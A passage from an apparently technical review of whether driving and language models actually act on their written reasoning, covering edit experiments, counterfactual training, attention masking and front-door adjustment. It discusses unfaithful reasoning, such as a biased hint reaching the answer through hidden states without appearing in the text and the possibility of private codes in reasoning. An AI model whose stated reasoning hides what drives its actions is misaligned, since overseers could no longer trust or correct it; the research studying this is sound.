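Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, tested four published models without training them further. They edited each model's reasoning, kept the other inputs the same and measured how far the path moved. Write Y(self) for the path that follows the model's own text, Y(T) for the path after an edit T, and D for the average distance between corresponding points. Then

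d(T) = D(Y(T), Y(self))

Δ(T) = d(T) − d(paraphrase)

The second formula applies the paraphrase control described earlier to distances instead of changed answers.

Two of the five edits remove the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with dots. The other three change the decision: a language model rewrites it (mistake), a fixed template contradicts it (negate), or a sentence from another scene replaces it (swap). To compare models, the researchers divided each effect by the distance the path moved when they blanked the cameras, which was between 2.37 and 3.28 meters. The resulting percentages are:

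| Model and dataset | Delete | Dots | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over both models, removing the content had an effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for changing the decision. Rewriting the decision did have some effect on AutoVLA. ORION's planner receives a vector summarizing the reasoning rather than the text itself, which may be why the meaning had so little effect.

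Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning had almost no effect on the path, but changing the decision stated in it moved the path by up to 19.46% of the camera response. So the text can influence the path, even though the model can apparently find much the same path without it.

The percentages don't measure how much of the path comes from the text, because blank cameras are an abnormal input and a model may respond with an abnormal path. In absolute terms, the largest edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 meters and its endpoint by 2.09 meters, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. That seems a moderate effect on a moving car from changing one sentence, though Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak.

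### Agreement and influence can come apart

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model stated, left or right, with the sideways position of its path's last point. The two agreed for AutoVLA in 187 of 202 scenes. Changing the content of AutoVLA's text barely moved the path, so this agreement is consistent with a common cause. That cause could be the navigation instruction, since "turn left" in X could lead both to the word "left" in the reasoning and to a left turn. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of 7.06 meters apart, so many of them were probably real turns.

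Alpamayo-1.5's rate of 71 of 155 can be this low even though edits change its path, if other things affect the path more than the text does. For example, a sentence might shift the car one meter to the left while a bend in the road shifts it six meters to the right.

The endpoint of a car's path can wrongly suggest that the car didn't do what its explanation described. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane curved right. Relative to the center of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 meters on the right to 0.54 meters on the left, as the text described.

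Curved roads probably don't explain the whole result. If left and right nudges were equally common on both kinds of bend, the effects of the bends would largely cancel out, and the left nudges should still end further left on average. But the median endpoints for Alpamayo-1.5 were only 0.01 meters apart. The car may also often return to the center of its lane after passing an obstacle, so that a measurement at the end of the path misses the nudge.

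Human judgments suggest that the model follows its text more often than the path endpoints suggest. Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning texts and set aside 50 that were inaccurate, unsafe or incoherent. Annotators judged the path consistent with the text in 74 of the remaining 100 cases. These texts include decisions about speed as well as direction, so this figure is not directly comparable with 71 of 155. A fairer test of direction would track the car's distance from the center of its lane over the whole path.

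The inconsistent cases matter for safety. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones.

### Writing that the road is clear

The test suggested for the earlier crosswalk example was to keep the images and change the sentence to "the crosswalk is empty". Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran almost exactly this test in a driving simulator. They put an obstacle in front of Alpamayo-1.5 and continuously replaced its reasoning with text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own reasoning, the model always stopped.

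With the replaced text, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the center of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car, the text had no effect. The reasoning could therefore override the images, but only when the obstacle was less conspicuous.

On an empty road, inserting text about a pedestrian or a car into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning made it slow down, and text about accelerating made it plan to go slightly further. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, it had traveled 20.1 meters less than normal. As a check, Nguyen and colleagues reinserted the model's own reasoning by the same method, and its predicted path did not change. The simulator looks different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably makes the images less useful to the model and the text more influential. They therefore treat these effect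 sizes as upper limits.

ORION's stated intentions about speed agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. But its response to inserted text depended little on the text's meaning. Inserting a text that ORION had written when it braked shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 meters. A researcher who tested only the original text might have concluded that ORION brakes because of what its text says.

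These results, from a different method and different scenes, support the contrast between models that Manalu and colleagues found. Both studies also found weaker effects overall in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo-1.5 received. But they note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

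### Removing an object from the images

Researchers can also change what the model sees and let it write new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues took objects that models had given as reasons for their actions, such as a stopped truck, and used an image-editing model to remove them, along with their shadows and reflections, from every relevant camera frame. After checking the results by hand, they had edited scenes covering 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

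None of the new reasoning texts treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, its new reasoning was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

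The car's past motion may explain such cases. Manalu and colleagues removed the truck from the images but left the car's recorded speed and positions unchanged. If the human driver had already begun to move around the truck, the model could have continued that movement from X. The researchers don't report how often the path and the new reasoning disagreed, so their example shows only that the two can disagree.

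If both the text and the path had changed, that would not have proved mediation either, because the missing truck could have affected them separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, cited by Yu, Feng and Elbaum, disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the reasoning changed as when it didn't. This result has the same problem, because more serious disturbances would presumably change both more often, even if the text had no effect on the path.

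### Conflicting results from CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models on 7,285 questions about what affects a car's behavior. For example, a green light may be why the car is proceeding, a pedestrian on the sidewalk would matter only if they stepped into the road, and a parked van may have no influence. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing.

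Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the predicted paths (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but with so few models, the true correlation could be considerably higher or lower. Comparing models also cannot show whether a model's text influences its path, because a model might reason badly and still follow its reasoning closely.

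The researchers also had the models plan a path under a changed premise, such as a red light instead of a green one, and compared the results with 1,000 reference paths. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Other models changed their paths too much. WiseAD did best, with a suitable change in 48.7% of cases. But the images still showed the original scene, so a model whose path didn't change may have been relying on the images instead of the premise.

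A more direct experiment used a single scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. Chembu and colleagues inserted five different reasoning texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. They repeated this with the images, the past motion or both hidden from the model. The results for two driving models were:

| What the model could use besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
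|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect of the text | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

OpenREAD's results suggest that it uses the text only when it lacks better information, so a test with the images present would not reveal that it can use the text. Two general-purpose models did not follow the inserted texts either, and their paths became meaningless when the images were hidden.

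The result for Alpamayo-1.5 conflicts with the two studies in which edits to its reasoning changed its path. The images may dominate when the light is green and the road is open, as they did with the stopped car in the simulator, but that cannot explain why the text still had no effect when the images and past motion were hidden. Perhaps the inserted text never reached the network that produces the path, or the model stopped working normally without its other inputs. Inserting a text known to change the path would have helped to rule out the first possibility. Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 recorded driving events in the format it was built for, so their evidence deserves more weight than a null result from one scene.

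### Models with a stronger link

Some developers train models specifically to act on what they write. The last of several training stages in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) aims to strengthen the model's reasoning and its alignment with the output. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often predicted better paths even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

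Foutter and colleagues then trained a model called Pinocchio to check whether reasoning matches the scene, whether its steps fit together and whether the path fits the reasoning. They used its scores as a reward for training a driving model. This raised measured faithfulness by 4% compared with an existing method that trains for agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% compared with training on path error alone. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its path by a process other than its stated reasoning. The driving model also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to images edited to show rare situations, but changing the images can affect the text and the path separately.

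*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a strong link. Its model outputs one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A lookup table converts the decision into a code for the planner. The code contains nothing from the language model's hidden states, so it cannot pass an unstated belief to the planner. But the planner also gets information about the scene separately, so it could learn to ignore the code.

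Zhang and colleagues discourage this by training on several decisions for the same scene. They supplement the human driver's path with versions at different speeds, each paired with a matching decision. Because the scene stays the same, the planner can produce the right path only by using the decision.

When the researchers forced the model to adopt a different decision, its path followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames. The path of MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar design, did so in 27% to 30% of frames. MindDrive's decision only selects one of several candidate paths, and in 86% of frames all the candidates were the same maneuver.

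Agreement between the stated decision and the planned path also improved. On the same set of recorded frames, the two disagreed 66.4% of the time for MindDrive and 0.4% for Commit2Drive. In simulated driving, they disagreed 83.5% of the time for MindDrive and 1.8% for Commit2Drive, although the Commit2Drive figure comes from only ten routes. Removing the alternative decisions from training raised Commit2Drive's disagreement rate from 2.0% to 25.0%, a larger increase than removing the lookup table or the special training objectives caused.

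The stronger link did not make the model drive worse. Its driving score was 78.50, compared with a published score of 78.04 for MindDrive and 73.24 when Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive themselves. But the car's motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The model makes a new plan at every step, so the car may never complete the maneuver stated a moment earlier.

The forced-decision test is strong evidence that Commit2Drive's stated decision causes its planned speed. It does not test the stated reasons for the decision, because the planner receives a code for slowing down without the reason. If brake lights ahead caused the decision to slow down but the model's explanation cited a pedestrian crossing, the planner would carry out the decision just as reliably.

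## Methods that force the answer to depend on the text

Commit2Drive's planner follows the stated decision partly because its training paired the same scene with several decisions. For language models, researchers have similarly paired one question with reasoning texts that lead to different answers. They have also hidden the question while the model answers, deleted it, or tried to correct the answers statistically.

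### Training on counterfactual texts

Paul and colleagues found that models do not reliably use their reasoning, and proposed a training method called FRODO. It uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads the question and the reasoning, then answers.

A larger model supplied correct reasoning for the training questions and counterfactual reasoning that leads to a different answer. The writing model learned to prefer the correct texts. The answering model learned from three losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small. With c and y for the correct reasoning and answer, and c′ and y′ for the counterfactual ones, they are

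L(answer) = −log p(y | x, c)

L(counterfactual) = −log p(y′ | x, c′)

L(margin) = max(0, 1 − [s(x, c, y) − s(x, c′, y)])

where s is the model's raw score for an answer. The counterfactual loss rewards a wrong answer when the reasoning leads to it, so a model that answers from the question alone cannot do well on both of the first two losses. The margin loss rewards the model for scoring the correct answer higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. (The paper prints this loss with the opposite sign, which would reward the reverse and is presumably a misprint.)

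On StrategyQA, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FRODO reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 65.1% after ordinary training on correct reasoning. Counterfactual reasoning lowered the FRODO model's accuracy by 39.9 points and the ordinarily trained model's by 32.2. Paul and colleagues interpret the larger drop as greater reliance on the text, but each drop is about 49% of that model's accuracy. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical relationships, the drop was 31.2 points with FRODO and 29.2 with ordinary training, but it was slightly smaller with FRODO as a share of accuracy.

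Later tests in *CASE* show that the learned dependence can be narrow. After FRODO training, counterfactual reasoning changed 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 7.4% of answers, down from 47.0% before training. The trained model followed reasoning that contradicted its answer, but it could usually reach the same answer without any reasoning text.

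### Training and masking in CASE

CASE trains a single model on four kinds of example:

| Examples | Question | Reasoning text | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original, x | Correct, c | Correct, y |
| Counterfactual text | Original, x | Leads to a wrong answer, c′ | That wrong answer, y′ |
| Biased question | With a false hint, x′ | Correct, c | Correct, y |
| Empty question | Removed, ∅ | Correct, c | Correct, y |

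The false hint is a sentence saying that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer. The corresponding losses, averaged over the examples, are

L(main) = −log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c)

L(text) = −log p(y′ | x, c′)

L(bias) = −log p(y | x′, c)

L(empty) = −log p(y | ∅, c)

and training minimizes their sum. Only the main loss covers the words of the reasoning. The others cover just the answer, so the model learns to follow a counterfactual text without learning to write one.

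The researchers justify these losses with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They want I(C; Y) and I(C; Y | X) to be high, so that the text C predicts the answer Y even for a fixed question X, and I(X; Y | C) to be low, so that the question adds little once the text is known. They prove that the losses raise lower bounds on the first two quantities, but these describe the training data, which training does not change. The proofs therefore show that the model's predictions come to match data in which the answer depends on the text, but only tests can show whether the model's answers depend on the text it generates.

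CASE also masks the question when the model answers, by setting the attention weights from answer tokens to question tokens to zero in every layer. The question stays visible while the model generates its reasoning. The mask leaves multiple-choice options visible, and on true-or-false questions it covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because masking all of them might leave the model unable to identify the statement it has to judge.

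The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 ARC-Easy questions. The middle columns, except accuracy and the truncation score, give the share of answers that changed. The combined score is the geometric mean of the three text measures and 1 minus the changed-question share.

| Version | Accuracy | Dots for text | Truncation | Counterfactual text | Changed question | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
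| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Masking only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Training and masking | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |
| Training, then question deleted | 93.8% | 0.374 | 0.066 | 0.994 | 0.202 | 0.374 |

CASE had the highest combined score in every test across three models and four datasets, on average 37% above the best rival method. It averaged 74.88% accuracy, compared with 74.80% for the most accurate rival in each case and about 70.3% for the original models. Some of that gain probably comes from learning to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that wrote the training texts.

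Most of the rise in the combined score comes from the mask, and part of it is nearly automatic. When dots replace the reasoning and the mask hides the question, the answer tokens can attend only to dots and a list of options. A model guessing at random among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time. The 0.636 therefore shows that the model cannot easily answer without seeing the question, as the mask was designed to ensure, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to reason from its text.

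### What the mask lets through

The mask removes the direct route from question to answer, but the hidden states at the reasoning text's positions were computed while the question was in view. Write H(C) for these states. In symbols, faithful reasoning as *CASE* defines it requires

p(y | x, c) = p(y | c)

but the mask guarantees only

p(y | x, h(C)) = p(y | h(C)).

The researchers acknowledge this and count any information from the question that remains in H(C) as mediated by the reasoning. But a person who reads the reasoning sees only C, and an uninformative word such as "so" could carry the professor's opinion to the answer without the reader noticing.

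Other research suggests that such states can affect answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) moved the stored states at filler tokens from one example to another and found that they carried example-specific information and affected the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used attention masks to study how filler helps Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. In one condition, preventing the filler tokens from attending to each other lowered accuracy more than preventing them from attending to the question, which suggests that they build on each other's hidden states.

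CASE's own results on StrategyQA show a sign of the leak. The researchers masked varying amounts of the question, then changed the question while keeping the reasoning text the same. Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed in 22.6% of cases with no masking, 48.0% with 80% of the question masked, and 65.0% with all of it masked. The researchers attribute the rise to the difficulty of judging a statement the model cannot see. But if the answer depended only on the text, the answers before and after the change would be random draws from the same distribution, and with only two possible answers they would differ at most half the time. The excess over 50% probably came from information about the question in the hidden states at the text's positions, unless unreadable answers counted as changes or some of the question escaped the mask.

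On ARC-Easy, by contrast, changing the question altered only one of the 500 answers. A leak may matter little when the text makes clear which option to choose.

The same problem can affect measurements. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses masks to compare a model's answers when it has access to both the prompt and the reasoning, only the reasoning, or only the prompt. If the model had access to the prompt when it computed the states at the reasoning positions, the reasoning-only answers may still reflect information that the text of the reasoning does not contain.

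### Rereading the text without the question

Deleting the question and running the model again on the text alone ensures that the question can affect the answer only through the text, because the model then computes every hidden state from that text. Deleting the question can also remove information the answer needs. For example, a text that explains how Poseidon and Neptune are alike does not reveal whether the question was "Are they similar?" or "Are they different?"

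*CASE* reports that deletion works less well than masking (last row of the table above), but the results in that row are hard to reconcile with a complete deletion. If the question is gone and the text is the same, changing the question should affect the answer only through the answer options or random sampling, yet 20.2% of answers changed. When dots replaced the text as well, the model still gave its original answer 62.6% of the time. Perhaps the tests left part of the question in place. The 0.6-point difference in accuracy amounts to only three questions.

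Better evidence comes from a model trained to work this way. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, have a model write a short text about a question, delete the question, and predict the answer from the text. The reward for a text c is

R = log p(y | c) − log p0(y | c0)

where p0 is the model before training and c0 is the text it wrote for the same question. The reward is high if the new text makes the correct answer more probable than the old one did. The model samples several texts for each question, and training favors those with above-average rewards. A penalty for texts the original model would find improbable discourages private codes.

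For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. Accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B was:

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
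| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

Deletion lowered scores by 13.2 points on MMLU and 6.2 on GSM8K, but hardly changed them on the other tasks. MMLU questions can be long, and the model had at most 150 tokens to preserve the relevant information.

Training visibly improved the model's reasoning on addition. The original model listed the numbers and then wrote a wrong total, while the trained model added them one at a time and wrote each running total.

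Viteri and colleagues also damaged the texts, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC-Challenge, the text-only model lost an average of 25.0 points more accuracy than the comparison model. The extra loss was 5.3 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU, and on addition the text-only model lost slightly less. A model that can't see the question would be expected to lose more accuracy when the text is damaged, so these figures largely confirm that removing the question worked.

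The deletion also does not ensure that the text contains an argument. A text consisting only of "The answer is B" earns a high reward if B is correct. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model usually cannot work out the answer while reading a hard question, so it has to use the text to reason. This is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but less so for a science question whose answer the model remembers. On ARC-Challenge, removing tokens from the start of the text widened the gap between the two models by 43.9 points, while removing them from the end widened it by only 6.9. This may be because many of the texts give the answer early.

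The texts also helped other models predict the answers to GSM8K problems, including GPT-2, which is much weaker and could hardly decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence against a private code, although GPT-2 could also benefit if the text simply stated the answer. The researchers claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. They accept that the model could reach the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterward.

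### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment is a statistical method for estimating a causal effect when a hidden common cause, U, influences both the cause and the outcome. It requires an observable mediator. In a standard example, a gene might influence both smoking and lung cancer, but if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking by measuring tar.

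Applied to prompts and reasoning texts, the formula is

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σc P(c | x) Σx′ P(y | c, x′) P(x′)

where Σc means a sum over all reasoning texts and Σx′ a sum over all prompts. P(c | x) is the effect of the prompt on the text. The inner sum is the effect of the text on the answer, averaged over prompts so that the prompt cannot act as a common cause of both. Three conditions have to hold:

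- The prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning text.
- The prompt and the text have no open common cause.
- Any common cause of the text and the answer operates through the prompt, so that adjusting for the prompt removes its influence.

The formula also needs positivity, but reasoning about one math problem would almost never occur in response to another.

The first condition fails if the hint affects the answer without going through the text. Suppose half of all prompts contain a hint for B, the model writes the same kinds of text with or without the hint, and the hint directly raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.80. For any text, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45. The formula therefore gives 0.45 with or without the hint, which implies an effect of zero when the true effect is 0.70.

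Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, use the formula to try to remove biases that models learned from their training data. They sample many reasoning texts for a question, convert each to a vector and group similar vectors. The text nearest the center of each group represents it. For each representative text, they find training examples with similar faulty reasoning and show the model both the faulty and the corrected versions. The model then improves the representative text and answers, several times over. The final vote is

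P(y | do(X = x)) ≈ Σk (share of texts in group k) × (share of group k's answers that are y)

With Llama 3, accuracy on GSM8K was 88.0%, compared with 82.4% for self-consistency, which takes a plain vote over several texts. On product reviews altered to mislead a model about the sentiment toward one feature, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.7%. On the original reviews, it fell from 80.6% to 79.8%.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, apply a similar procedure to social stereotypes. One question describes a retiree and a high schooler discussing risky behavior and asks which of them is a risk-taker. The correct response is that nobody can tell. In the first round, six of ten answers named the high schooler. The three groups of texts had weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and after the second round the score for "can't answer" was

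0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

On the age questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 50.5% with self-consistency and 99.0% with the new method. On the sexual orientation questions, however, Qwen-3 did worse with the method (88.8%) than with a plain prompt (91.9%).

These improvements are useful, but they are poor evidence that the answers now depend on the original reasoning. In the example, the method helped because the model departed from the texts it was given. The conclusion of the text representing the second group was that the high schooler was the risk-taker, but three of the five answers based on it were "can't answer". The conclusion of the third group's text was that the risk-taker was the retiree, and none of the five answers based on it matched.

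The causal assumptions are also doubtful. The question stays in the prompt when the model answers, so nothing enforces the first condition. Zhang and colleagues describe U as a hidden idea or implicit result that a model may follow instead of its written reasoning. They leave out any link between U and the text to simplify the graph, but a hidden belief that shapes both the text and the answer is the case that needs ruling out.

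A more basic difficulty is that running a fixed model on x already gives P(y | do(X = x)), because the researcher chooses the prompt. Biased training data shaped the model's weights, but the weights do not vary with the prompt, so they cannot confound its effect. If the three conditions held and the estimates were accurate, the formula would return the model's ordinary answers, biases included. The improvement must therefore come from some other part of the procedure, most likely the examples of corrected reasoning. When Yang and colleagues chose these examples at random instead of by similarity, a combined score for fairness and fluency on one half of the StereoSet benchmark fell from 86 to 80. Removing the grouping step lowered the score from 86 to 82.

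### A text that matters but leaves things out

Even if the answer depended perfectly on the text, the hint problem would remain. In CASE's training, the false hint appears only alongside a finished, correct text, and the loss covers only the answer. The model learns not to let the hint change an answer that the text already supports, but it isn't trained to resist the hint while writing the text.

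A model could therefore write the low-viscosity argument about the coin on mercury without mentioning the professor. The mask would then make the model answer from that argument, and deleting the question would enforce this more strictly. Both versions would meet the definition in *CASE*. They could also meet the completeness condition in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which requires that the prompt add almost no information about the answer once the text is known.

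Forcing the answer to depend on the text gives people more control. Someone who noticed the faulty argument could correct the text and expect the answer to change, even if they didn't know about the professor's influence.
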